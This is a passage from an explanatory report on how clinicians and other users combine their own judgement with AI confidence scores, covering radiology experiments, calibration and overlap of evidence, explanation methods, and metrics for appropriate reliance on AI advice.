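In the last row, she has seen everything the program found, plus something that counts against pneumonia, such as last year's film with the same shadow. Her own 30% is then the right answer, and she should ignore the score. The average of 45% is right only if *k* is about 7.

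The screen doesn't show *k*, and the checks in the previous section can't reveal it, because calibration and discrimination describe only the program, while overlap depends on both the program and the user. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines overlap as the share of the AI's information that is redundant given what the person already knows. It also cites a 2025 proof by Peng and others that, except under restrictive conditions, combining two calibrated predictions can't be relied on to outperform both of them without data on how they vary together.

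Li and Steyvers's rule, to follow whoever is more likely to be right, works only if both chances of being right take the disagreement into account. The program is 60% sure of pneumonia, and the radiologist is 70% sure there is none. Her 70% is the share of clear films among all those she gives a 30% chance of pneumonia. Among the ones that the program also marks 60%, as few as 15% may be clear, so she could be wrong to keep her answer just because 70% is higher than 60%. To work out the chances that apply when they disagree, she needs to know how much her reading and the program's overlap.

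### The threshold for acting

How much the overlap matters depends on the decision. If the probability of pneumonia is *p*, treating everyone like this patient costs (1 − *p*) × the cost of a false positive, on average, and treating no one costs *p* × the cost of a false negative. Treatment is the better choice when *p* is above

cost of a false positive ÷ (cost of a false positive + cost of a false negative)

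If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold for treatment is a 50% probability of pneumonia. A radiologist who averages the readings gets 45% and leaves the patient untreated. That is the wrong decision if the readings are independent, because the probability is then 85%. It is also wrong if her reading adds nothing to the program's, because the probability is then 60%. Leaving the patient untreated is right only if *k* is above 5.79, which requires her to have evidence against pneumonia that the program lacks.

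The same mistake may do no harm if the consequences of a wrong decision are different. If missing a pneumonia is twice as bad as treating a healthy patient, the threshold falls to 33%, and she should treat at 45%, 60% or 85%. If the treatment is risky enough to put the threshold at 70%, the right decision depends on the overlap, since she should treat at 85% but not at 60%.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

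In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first circulated in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues studied how professionals weigh such scores. They showed 227 radiologists chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford's hospitals. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: the X-ray alone, with AI probabilities, with the clinical history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), and with both. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to give the probability that it was present, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

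The probabilities came from CheXpert, a model that Stanford researchers had trained on 224,316 chest X-rays without clinical histories. Participants saw 50 example films with the model's output and, before they could start, had to answer a question about which information the model used.

The experiment had three designs:

| Design | Radiologists | What each one read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 60 patients once each, 15 per condition |
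| 2 | 33 | 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart |
| 3 | 35 | 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it |

Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers had five chest specialists read every film with the patient's history. They counted a finding as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a white patch in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and the space around it.

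On these findings, CheXpert's AUROC for separating films with a finding from films without it was 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of radiologist and AI would have reached 0.88. The average effects of the two kinds of help were as follows, with distances in percentage points:

| | Distance from the AI's probability | Distance from the specialists' answer | Seconds per patient |
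|---|---|---|---|
| Film alone | 21.2 | 22.6 | 154 |
| Effect of adding the AI | −4.0 | +0.3 | +6 |
| Effect of adding the history | −0.1 | −0.9 | +8 |

The radiologists used the AI, since their probabilities moved towards it. But they got no closer to the specialists' answer, and the increase of 0.3 points is too small to distinguish from zero. The clinical history did bring them closer, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

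The average effect was about zero because gains in some cases offset losses in others. The AI helped when it gave a probability below 20%, a confident prediction that the finding was absent, and did harm when its probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that the finding was absent. Someone who weighs information perfectly can't do worse by getting more of it, because she can always give it no weight. The losses in the middle of the range therefore mean that the radiologists weighed the AI's probabilities wrongly.

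### How the researchers identified the errors

Agarwal and colleagues describe a radiologist's final probability with the equation

log(final odds) = *b* × log(AI factor) + *d* × log(own odds)

The AI's evidence multiplies the odds by the AI factor, which is 13.5 in the pneumonia example. A perfect reasoner has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses only the part of the factor that is new to her, 13.5 ÷ *k*. The equation allows for two errors. A radiologist may give the AI less weight than her own reading (*b* < *d*), which the researchers call automation neglect. Or she may use the full 13.5 even though she has already counted some of the same evidence, which they call signal dependence neglect.

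To tell these apart, the researchers needed each radiologist's opinion of the same patient with and without the AI, so they used only the second and third designs. They took the radiologist's own odds from her unaided report. To find out what the AI added, they trained a machine-learning model to predict the specialists' answer from her unaided reports and the AI's probabilities. They also used other radiologists' readings of the same film to correct for day-to-day variation in her impression of it.

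They then compared three versions of the equation. In the first, radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. In the second, they allow for the overlap on the finding in question, and in the third they also take account of the patient's other findings. The first version fitted much better, with a misfit statistic of 3.3, against 32.2 and 29.3 for the other two. Its estimates were *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of its full weight.

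With these weights, the radiologist in the pneumonia example would move from 30% to 48%. If the readings are independent, she should move to 85%, so 48% is far too low. It is also too low if her own reading adds nothing. But if she had already seen everything the program found, she should have stayed at 30%, and moving to 48% would lead her to treat a patient she would rightly have left alone without the AI. This is because the threshold for treatment is about a third, based on the researchers' estimate that the median radiologist in the experiment considered a false positive half as bad as a false negative.

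If *d* is 1, a radiologist who only underweights the AI moves in the right direction but not far enough, so she never does worse than she would without it. A radiologist who ignores the overlap can move too far or in the wrong direction. Suppose an obvious patch has led her to put the chance of pneumonia at 60%, and the program gives 20%. Since the base rate is 10%, the 20% looks like mild evidence for pneumonia, and treating it as independent raises her estimate to 77%. But the program examined the same patch, and films with such an obvious patch would normally score much higher, so its 20% is a reason to go below 60%.

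The researchers estimate that ignoring the overlap would move radiologists in the wrong direction like this in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's probability took radiologists 4.2 points further from the specialists' answer, while ideal use would have brought them 8.5 points closer. The equation also accounts for why seeing an AI probability between 20% and 60% raised the radiologists' average probability, although ideal use would have lowered it.

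Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. Fear of being sued for a missed finding therefore can't fully explain the results, since it would lead radiologists to adopt the higher of the two probabilities.

Agarwal and colleagues then worked out who should decide each case, given the AI's probability and a cost of about $10 for a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, even if a missed finding is extremely costly, a radiologist should be involved in only 51% of cases, and in most of those she should not see the AI's probability. They conclude that cases should usually go to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and rarely to a radiologist who sees the AI's probability. This holds only while radiologists make errors in combining the evidence, because one who combined it correctly should see the AI's probability far more often.

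A more accurate AI would not necessarily solve the problem. In the model by Amin and colleagues, people always double-count the evidence they share with the AI. When the overlap is small, the AI helps them anyway. When it is moderate, a weak AI makes their decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. When it is high, the person alone decides best until the AI is good enough to do better alone, and combining the two is never the best option. The overlap also stays roughly constant as the AI improves, provided it keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. The model does not include learning, so these results describe people who never get better at using the advice.

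### Objections to the estimates

The size of the underweighting is the weakest of these results. The estimate of 0.26 uses the radiologists' slider settings without correction. When Agarwal and colleagues first recalibrated each radiologist's unaided probabilities, they got *b* = 0.60 and *d* = 0.64, so the AI's evidence had nearly the same weight as the radiologist's own. All three versions of the equation fitted much worse after recalibration, although the one with independence still fitted best. The finding that radiologists ignore the overlap is therefore more secure than the finding that they give the AI too little weight compared with themselves. Even if they underweight the AI on average, they may still rely on it too much for particular films, as other radiology studies have found.

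A second objection is that the answer key, the average opinion of five specialists, is a reasonable standard but not the truth about the patient. When the researchers used the other participants' average opinion instead, the AI dropped from the 78th percentile of radiologists to the 43rd or the 48th, depending on whether those participants had seen the history. The claim that the AI beats most radiologists therefore depends heavily on the standard. The alternative standards still showed no large average benefit from the AI, with effects ranging from 0.6 points closer to the answer to 1.9 points further away.

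The method also assumes that the sliders record every feature of the film that influenced both the radiologist and the AI. If they omit one, the estimate of what the AI adds will be wrong. The researchers registered the experiment in advance, but not this equation or the tests comparing its versions.

The radiologists also differed, with 48% doing better with the AI on the two main findings. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed the data for all 15 findings with AI probabilities and counted yes-or-no answers as right or wrong. Accuracy rose from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy gained more, by about half a percentage point per standard deviation. This fits the theory, since weighing a score properly requires knowing roughly how good one's own reading is. But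 the association is small, and it was no longer significant when Martin measured calibration using expected calibration error with ten bins.

Finally, the participants were new to this AI and never learned which of their answers were right. The weight people give an AI can change a lot with experience. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced a program for detecting pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first they rejected 30% of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. The drop doesn't show that they got better at weighing the program's findings, because radiologists who simply stopped checking would also reject fewer.

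### When a calibrated score misleads a sensible user

The errors in the radiology experiment were the radiologists' own. But Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, prove that a calibrated score can mislead even someone who uses it sensibly. They define a sensible user as one who, all else equal, is never less inclined to act when the score or her own confidence is higher.

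Their proof includes an example with six groups of patients. With 100 patients in each group and illustrative numbers, it looks like this:

| Her own confidence in pneumonia | Score 40% | Score 50% | Score 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20 ill | – | – |
| Medium | 20 ill | 80 ill | – |
| High | 80 ill | 20 ill | 80 ill |

The score is perfectly calibrated. Of the 300 patients marked 40%, 120 are ill, and the other two columns also match their labels. Her own confidence is sound too, because 20% of the patients in the low row are ill, 50% in the medium row and 60% in the high row.

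The problem is in the middle column, where the patients she is more confident about are less likely to be ill. This could happen if many of them have an old scar that looks like pneumonia to both her and the program. With a threshold of 50%, the best policy is to treat the three groups with 80 ill patients each, which gives the right decision for 480 of the 600 patients. But she would then have to treat patients marked 50% when her confidence is medium and not when it is high, which no sensible user would think of doing. Without that reversal, the best she can do is treat both groups marked 50%, which gives the right decision for 420 patients.

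Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a score human-aligned if the true rate of illness never falls when the score, the user's confidence or both go up. Some sensible way of using an aligned score is also the best possible way. A developer can align a score by sorting past cases by the user's own confidence and recalibrating the score separately for each group. In the table, a patient marked 50% would now get 20% in the high row and 80% in the medium row. A radiologist who treated everyone above 50% would be right about all 480.

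This also solves the problem of combining the 60% and the 30%. The hospital looks up past films that she put at about 30% and the program scored at about 60%, and calculates what share showed pneumonia. If it was 85%, the two readings were effectively independent, and if it was 60%, her reading added nothing to the program's. She has to enter her own probability before she sees the score, and she must not adjust the new score for her reading, which it already includes.

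The method needs a lot of data. Three levels of user confidence and eight bands of scores make 24 combinations, and estimating the rate in one of them to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 films with confirmed answers. Covering all 24 would take about 2,400 films if they were spread evenly, and more in practice because they won't be. Agarwal and colleagues point out that people might also change what they report once they know that a system will combine their report with its own prediction.

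The theorem proves that misleading scores exist but doesn't show that they are common. To look for them in practice, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez reanalysed 15,063 judgements that Vodrahalli and others had collected on the four tasks used in the study of inflated scores. The city task had almost perfectly aligned scores and was the only one in which people with the AI did better than the AI alone. But four tasks are very few, and they also differ in other ways.

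*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports a later experiment in which the researchers varied the alignment themselves. Participants guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile of 65 red and black cards. They saw 21 of the cards, made a guess, saw the AI's probability of red and could then change their guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated. For one group, the researchers chose the visible cards so that, among piles with the same AI score, those with fewer red cards tended to look redder. Among participants who started with the worse guess, those in this group switched to the better one less often than those in the aligned groups, by at least 15 percentage points.

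The groups in that comparison also saw different cards, so a fourth group offers a cleaner one. It saw cards chosen in the same misleading way, but the researchers had recalibrated the AI's scores using participants' confidence. This group's final guesses improved by only about 2 points. The recalibration removed only part of the misalignment, shrinking the largest reversal from 20 points to 12, so a more thorough correction might do better. So far, the evidence that misalignment does harm is stronger than the evidence that recalibration repairs it.

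### What an explanation would have to show

Recalibration gives the average overlap for all films with the same two readings, but it can't show whether the overlap is large or small on this film. An explanation might. This is a more precise version of the argument from the scar, in which a highlighted region lets the radiologist see whether the program has found something she hadn't already noticed.

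Suppose her 30% rests on a shadow at the base of the right lung, which multiplies the odds by 3, and a fever, which multiplies them by 1.29. The program highlights the same shadow. She now knows that the readings overlap, but not by how much. The shadow may account for nearly all of the program's factor of 13.5, or for a small part of it, with the rest coming from a faint texture she missed. A highlighted region gives a location, and she needs a strength. If the program showed that the shadow contributed a factor of 3 and the texture 4.5, she could count the shadow once and add the fever:

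10/90 × 3 × 4.5 × 1.29 = 1.93, or 66%

So the explanation would have to break the score down into pieces of evidence that the radiologist can match with her own, give the strength of each, and show which information the program didn't have. It would also have to reflect accurately how the program reached its score. This is hard to do for an image classifier, because its evidence may not divide into parts that a radiologist would recognise.

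Common explanations don't aim to show what the AI adds to what the user already knows. SHAP, a widely used method, divides a prediction among the inputs according to how far each one moved it. An input can move the prediction a long way without giving the user any new information. Guo, Wu and colleagues adapted SHAP to address this in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025). They use past cases to estimate how much better an ideal decision-maker could do with the AI's output and people's decisions than with people's decisions alone. Their version, ILIV-SHAP, then shows how each input contributes to that improvement instead of to the prediction. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) had similarly suggested drawing attention to information that the AI uses and people don't.

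In one experiment, crowdworkers who saw ILIV-SHAP alongside ordinary SHAP improved more over their unaided decisions than those who saw only ordinary SHAP or no explanation. This is the most direct evidence that an explanation can help with overlap. But the participants weren't professionals, and the method estimates what people usually overlook, not what this radiologist overlooked today. If she has already spotted a faint texture that most of her colleagues miss, the explanation will still present it as new.

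A simpler kind of explanation is a general statement of what the program uses, such as "this score is based on the X-ray only". It takes almost no effort to provide, and the radiologist can tell from it that her knowledge of the fever is separate evidence but her reading of the X-ray is not. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had this information and still treated the AI's reading as independent of theirs. Knowing that two readings overlap isn't enough to work out how far to discount them. The radiologists saw no explanations of individual cases, so the experiment doesn't show whether a breakdown by strength would have helped.

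A study could test whether an explanation conveys the overlap between the AI's evidence and the user's by varying that overlap while holding the score and the user's first reading fixed. If it does, people who see the explanation should move further towards the AI than people who see only the score when the AI's evidence is new to them, and less far when they have already counted it. If they move further in both cases, the explanation has only made the advice more persuasive.

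## Measuring whether people rely on the AI appropriately

To find out whether a display improves someone's judgement or only makes the advice more persuasive, a researcher has to know, for each case, what the person would have answered alone, what the AI recommended and what the person finally decided. Trust ratings and agreement rates, two common measures, each leave out at least one of these.

### Trust ratings and agreement rates

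People's opinions of a system only loosely predict how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who said they relied more on the AI followed more of its advice, but their ratings accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed it.

Trust ratings can also stay almost the same when behaviour changes. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had 199 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine, with advice from an AI. People who also saw highlights of the words that had influenced the AI were more likely to switch from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one. Yet their average trust rating was 4.40 out of 7, compared with 4.45 for people who saw no highlights. A rating given at the end also covers the whole system, so it can't show which recommendations a person trusted.

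Agreement percentage is the share of final decisions that match the AI's. It is a flawed measure of reliance because people often agree with the AI before they see its answer. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) compared data from four studies of clinicians. Radiologists reading knee scans ended up agreeing with the AI in 71% of cases, and orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures in 72%. But when they had first been wrong and the AI was right, the radiologists mostly kept their own answer, while the orthopaedists mostly switched.

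### One clinician, two displays

Suppose a clinician decides whether each of 200 films shows pneumonia, then sees the AI's answer and can change hers. Her first answer is right on 140 films. The AI is right on 155, including 110 of the 140 she got right and 45 of the 60 she got wrong. She never changes her answer when the AI agrees with it, so only the 75 films on which they disagree matter. The hospital then tests a new display. For simplicity, her first answers and the AI's advice stay the same.

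| Her first answer | AI's answer | Her final answer | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 110 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 27 | 36 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 18 | 9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 18 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 12 | 15 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 15 | 15 |
| **Final answers right** | | | **155** | **161** |

With the old display, she does exactly as well as the AI alone. With the new one, she gets 161 right, which is more than she or the AI gets alone. But she now abandons 15 of her own right answers instead of 12, so she misdiagnoses three more patients whom she would have diagnosed correctly without the AI. If she picked the right answer in every disagreement, she would get 185 right.

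### The measures and what they miss

| Measure | Formula | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement percentage | Final answers that match the AI's ÷ all cases | 164/200 = 82% | 176/200 = 88% |
| Switch percentage | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 39/75 = 52% | 51/75 = 68% |
| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches to a right AI answer ÷ cases where she was first wrong and the AI right | 27/45 = 60% | 36/45 = 80% |
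| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right answers kept ÷ cases where she was first right and the AI wrong | 18/30 = 60% | 15/30 = 50% |
| Automation bias ratio | Odds of giving up a right answer for a wrong one from the AI ÷ odds of keeping it | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Conservatism bias ratio | Odds of keeping a wrong answer against a right one from the AI ÷ odds of switching | 0.63 | 0.21 |

A clinician who never looked at the AI would still have an agreement percentage of 62.5%. Switch percentage, as Zhang and colleagues define it, avoids this by counting only disagreements, but it treats a switch to a wrong answer the same as a switch to a right one. The denominator also varies between papers; Campagner and colleagues divide by all recommendations, which would lower the 52% to 19.5%.

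Schemmer and colleagues introduced relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) to separate good switches to the AI's answer from bad ones. The two have to be read together, because someone who follows all the advice has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%. Both measures leave out the 15 films on which the AI made the same mistake as the clinician, even though the AI's agreement might stop her from looking again.

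An older approach counts those 15 films as overreliance because her final answer matches a wrong recommendation. By that count, she overrelies on the AI for 27 films with the old display, though the AI changed her answer on only 12 of them. Raees and Papangelis (2026) found this approach in 10 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*.

The two odds ratios come from work on "technology dominance", meaning the influence a system has over human decisions, by Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *AI Shall Have No Dominion*. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases with that outcome divided by the number of all other cases. For automation bias with the old display, this gives

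(12 ÷ 188) ÷ (18 ÷ 182) = 0.65

Fregosi and colleagues used the same ratios in their study of logic puzzles. Campagner and colleagues, who call conservatism bias "self-anchoring bias", see no significant sign of automation bias when the ratio is close to 1 or below. That is a lenient standard. With the new display the clinician gives up half of her right answers whenever the AI contradicts them, and her ratio is exactly 1. (The paper equates a ratio of 1 with an RSR of 0, but by its own formula the RSR is 50%.)

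Campagner and colleagues also expect the ratios to be more precise than RSR because they use all 200 cases, but the extra cases add almost no information. With 1,000 films and the same 30 conflicts in which the clinician was right and the AI was wrong, the ratio would be 0.66 instead of 0.65, and its uncertainty would still come from those 30.

When people give a number instead of a yes or no, researchers often use the weight of advice:

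weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

A radiologist who moves from 30% to 48% after seeing the AI's 60% has a weight of advice of 0.6, because she moved 18 points of the 30 between her first estimate and the AI's. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The measure doesn't show how far she should have moved. With the previous section's numbers, the right weight is 1.8 if the two readings are independent and 0 if hers already includes everything the AI found. Some papers take the absolute value of both differences, so a move from 30% down to 12% also counts as 0.6. For yes-or-no answers, the weight of advice shows only whether someone switched.

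### Better judgement or more following

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, warn that accuracy can rise just because people follow the AI more often. They split final decisions into those that follow the AI and those that override it, which leads to a simple rule:

final accuracy − AI's accuracy = correct overrides − wrong overrides

where all four are shares of the total cases. With the old display the clinician makes 18 overrides of each kind, so she only matches the AI. With the new one she makes 15 correct overrides and 9 wrong ones, so she beats it by 6 films.

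Comparing the clinician with someone who decides at random whether to follow the AI shows how much of her improvement comes from following it more often. The AI is right in 45 of the 75 disagreements, so following it more often helps even without judgement. Following it in a random 52% of disagreements would give about 148 right answers, and following it in a random 68% would give about 150. The clinician rises from 155 to 161, so most of her gain comes from choosing better when to follow the AI.

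RAIR and RSR show the same thing. Someone who follows a random 30% of the advice has a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 70%. The two add up to 100% for anyone who follows advice at random, whatever share they follow. The clinician's add up to 120% with the old display and 130% with the new one.

In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants without highlighted words mostly kept their own answers whether the advice was right or wrong. Their RSR was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but their RAIR was only 30%, so the sum was barely above 100%. With highlighted words, the sum was 108%, which suggests slightly better judgement.

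A single combined score for appropriate reliance can hide whether people can tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the study found no evidence that they helped people make that distinction. Participants overrode 37.7% of the wrong advice when they saw explanations and 40.0% when they didn't.

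Campagner and colleagues' combined score has a different problem. When the clinician and the AI are both right, the score counts the case as appropriate reliance only if the clinician's confidence goes up, so an expert who was already certain gets no credit.

### What a perfect user could have achieved

The clinician could reach 185 only if she knew whether she or the AI was right each time they disagreed. A fairer standard is the best result anyone could get from the information available. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calculates this for an imagined rational user who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's recommendation, and who knows how likely each answer is to be right given that information.

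Suppose the only clue in the 75 disagreements is whether the AI's confidence score is high or low:

| AI's score | Disagreements | AI right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 36 | 9 |
| Low | 30 | 9 | 21 |

The rational user follows the AI when the score is high and keeps the clinician's answer when the score is low. That gives 110 + 36 + 21 = 167 right answers, which Guo and colleagues call the rational benchmark. No user could avoid the remaining 18 errors in the disagreements, because nothing on the screen identifies them.

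The rational baseline is the better of two results, the clinician's alone and the AI's alone, which here is 155 films. The benchmark is 12 films higher, and that is the most this clinician and this AI can gain by working together. If every disagreement had the same confidence score, her best policy would be to follow the AI each time. The benchmark would then also be 155, and showing her that score could not help her beat the AI.

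Guo and colleagues then split the clinician's shortfall in two. *Reliance loss* comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss* comes from following it in the wrong cases. To separate them, they imagine a rational user who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the clinician does but can choose the best cases for it. If *R* is the benchmark, *R₀* the baseline, *Rₘ* the result of this restricted user and *B* the clinician's own result, then

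reliance loss = (*R* − *Rₘ*) ÷ (*R* − *R₀*)

discrimination loss = (*Rₘ* − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R₀*)

With the old display, she follows the AI in 39 of the cases where they disagree. The restricted user would choose all 39 from the disagreements with a high score and could expect 163.4 right answers.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements in which she follows the AI (ideal: 60%) | 52% | 68% |
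| Restricted user's right answers (*Rₘ*) | 163.4 | 164.6 |
| Her right answers (*B*) | 155 | 161 |
| Reliance loss | 30% | 20% |
| Discrimination loss | 70% | 30% |

With the old display she loses the whole possible gain of 12 films, mostly because she follows the AI in the wrong cases. The new display halves her total loss, and four fifths of that improvement comes from better discrimination. A hospital that wants to reduce the loss further should therefore help her tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, which a general warning to trust the AI less wouldn't do.

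This also resolves a contradiction that Guo and colleagues find in the usual definition of overreliance. With the old display, 27 of her 45 errors match a wrong recommendation and 18 come from rejecting a right one, so she seems to rely on the AI too much. But she follows it in only 52% of disagreements, and the ideal is 60%, so she relies on it too little.

They reached a similar conclusion when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues that used questions from a law school admission test. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people overrely on the AI. People did follow it somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Following it on the wrong questions reduced their performance more. In a study of fake hotel reviews by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even a rational user would have gained very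 little over always following it. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people and AI together doing better than the AI alone, whatever the display.

Campagner and colleagues object that Guo and colleagues' measure ignores whether people reject wrong advice. That is true of the reliance level, which is the share of disagreements in which someone follows the AI, but not of discrimination loss.

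A more serious difficulty is estimating the benchmark. A film or a review usually appears only once in a study, so nobody can count how often the AI is right on cases exactly like it. In their main analysis, Guo and colleagues let the rational user learn from the actual outcomes, which makes the benchmark too high. In the example, this method would give a benchmark of 185 and treat all 18 unavoidable errors as the clinician's fault. Their conclusions held when they also grouped similar cases to get a lower estimate. Still, a large discrimination loss may partly reflect information that no user had.

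### How to read a reliance study

1. **When did people answer?** RAIR and RSR require an answer before the AI's advice, and 20 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis' review collected one. But people may then stick to their first answer, and, as Schoeffer and colleagues note, many real jobs don't include this step. If a hospital will show the advice from the start, the study should include a group that sees it that way, and compare that group's accuracy with that of people working alone.

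2. **How much of the advice was wrong?** Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. This gave them plenty of errors to study. It also meant that, without highlighted words, people's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9% after they saw the advice, which says little about the effect of an AI that is right 86% of the time. Applying the study's RAIR and RSR to a hospital's own mix of disagreements gives a better estimate, provided people treat an AI that is rarely wrong in the same way.

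3. **Did the score carry information?** If scores are random, a study can show whether people follow them but not whether people can benefit from them. Look for the AUROC of the scores that participants saw, preferably for the disagreements alone.

4. **What did the comparison group see?** To test whether an explanation adds anything to a score, one group has to see the score and another the same score with the explanation. Schemmer and colleagues showed no scores to either group. Zhang and colleagues tested scores and explanations separately, so nobody saw both.

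5. **Was the AI real?** Seven of the 22 studies used a simulated one. Simulation lets researchers control the errors, but those errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. In one of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, a cardiologist wrote the explanations that participants believed came from the AI, and made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant.

6. **Who took part?** In 20 of the 22 studies, participants were lay people or crowdworkers. They may have had little knowledge of their own to set against the AI's advice, and that knowledge is what a professional needs for a correct override.

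7. **How many cases count towards each measure?** An RSR of 18 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 75%, so the drop to 50% in the example could easily be chance. Detecting such a drop reliably would take about 390 such conflicts per display, or some 2,600 films. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, collected 736 decisions from 46 physicians, but only 48 of them counted towards RSR. The number of people matters too, since one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. Zhang and colleagues tested explanations on nine participants.

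8. **What did a mistake cost?** Schemmer and colleagues paid 12 cents for each right answer. Zhang and colleagues paid 5 cents for a right answer and deducted 2 for a wrong one. Both schemes treat a missed case and a false alarm as equally bad. A doctor who considers a missed pneumonia worse has a lower threshold for treatment, so some of what RSR records as her failures may be sensible decisions.

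## Showing the score alone

A clean test of a confidence score compares people who see only the AI's recommendations with people who see the same recommendations plus the scores. Few studies do this. Many compare people who get recommendations with scores to people who get no AI help, so any gain could come from the recommendations, the scores or both.

### Pilots and icing

*Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an early test with professionals, using a neural network that helps pilots detect and handle ice forming on an aircraft in flight. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. Half knew only how reliable the system was overall, while the other half saw the system's confidence in its own performance, updated continually during the flight.

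The pilots who saw the system's updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls (losses of lift) caused by ice than the other group. They were more likely to reverse their first response to the ice if that response wasn't working, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. Both groups had the same decision aid and some information about its reliability, so the benefit seems to come from knowing how reliable the aid was at that moment.

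The result may not apply to a radiologist reading a film. The pilots could see whether their first response was working, so they had their own evidence to compare with the system's advice. The system's confidence score could also fall during an approach and lead them to reconsider. A radiologist gets one score for a still image and no such immediate feedback.

### A score changes when people follow the AI

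Later studies of AI confidence scores most often build on an experiment by Zhang and colleagues. They recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and asked them to judge whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The screen listed eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. Beside each fact, it showed how many in ten people with that characteristic earned more than that amount.

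After 20 practice cases, participants judged 40 more. For each one they gave their own answer, saw some information from the AI, and chose either their own answer or the AI's as final. They then learned whether they and the AI had been right.

The researchers varied three things, which made eight conditions with nine people in each:

- **The score.** Half of the participants saw it, in the form "correct *N* times out of 10 on individuals similar to this one". The researchers had checked that the scores were well calibrated.
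- **The AI's answer.** Half of the participants saw it. The others had to decide blind whether to hand the case to the AI.
- **The AI's knowledge.** For half of the participants, the AI used all eight facts. For the others it lacked marital status, the most informative one, and the researchers told them so.

Each participant got eight cases from each of five score bands, from 50–60% up to 90–100%. This provided plenty of cases in which the AI was unsure, but it lowered the AI's accuracy to 75%, from 84% on ordinary test cases. Without the AI, participants were right 65% of the time.

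Without scores, participants chose the AI's answer about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. With scores, they chose it much more often when the score was above 80%, but scores below 80% made little difference. The pattern was the same for participants who couldn't see the AI's answer, so they were willing to hand over a case on the basis of a high score alone.

The scores therefore made participants' reliance on the AI vary from case to case, as the researchers had hoped. But participants' final answers were not significantly more accurate with scores than without. They were no more accurate than the AI alone, even on cases where the AI's confidence was low.

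### Why accuracy didn't rise

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the same cases were hard for people and for the AI. Participants were less accurate than the AI in every score band, although the gap was smaller where the AI's confidence was low. A low score correctly indicated that the AI might be wrong, but participants' own answers were no more accurate. When the score was high, they usually agreed with the AI already, so their greater willingness to follow it changed few answers.

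The table below uses illustrative numbers to show how much this matters. The user is right on 65% of cases overall and the AI on 75%, as in the experiment. The last three columns differ only in how the user's errors are distributed.

| AI's score | AI right | User right: same cases are hard for both | User right: errors unrelated | User right: hard cases differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 55% | 53% | 65% | 77% |
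| 60–70% | 65% | 59% | 65% | 71% |
| 70–80% | 75% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 80–90% | 85% | 71% | 65% | 59% |
| 90–100% | 95% | 77% | 65% | 53% |
| **Best result using the score** | | **75%** | **77%** | **80.6%** |

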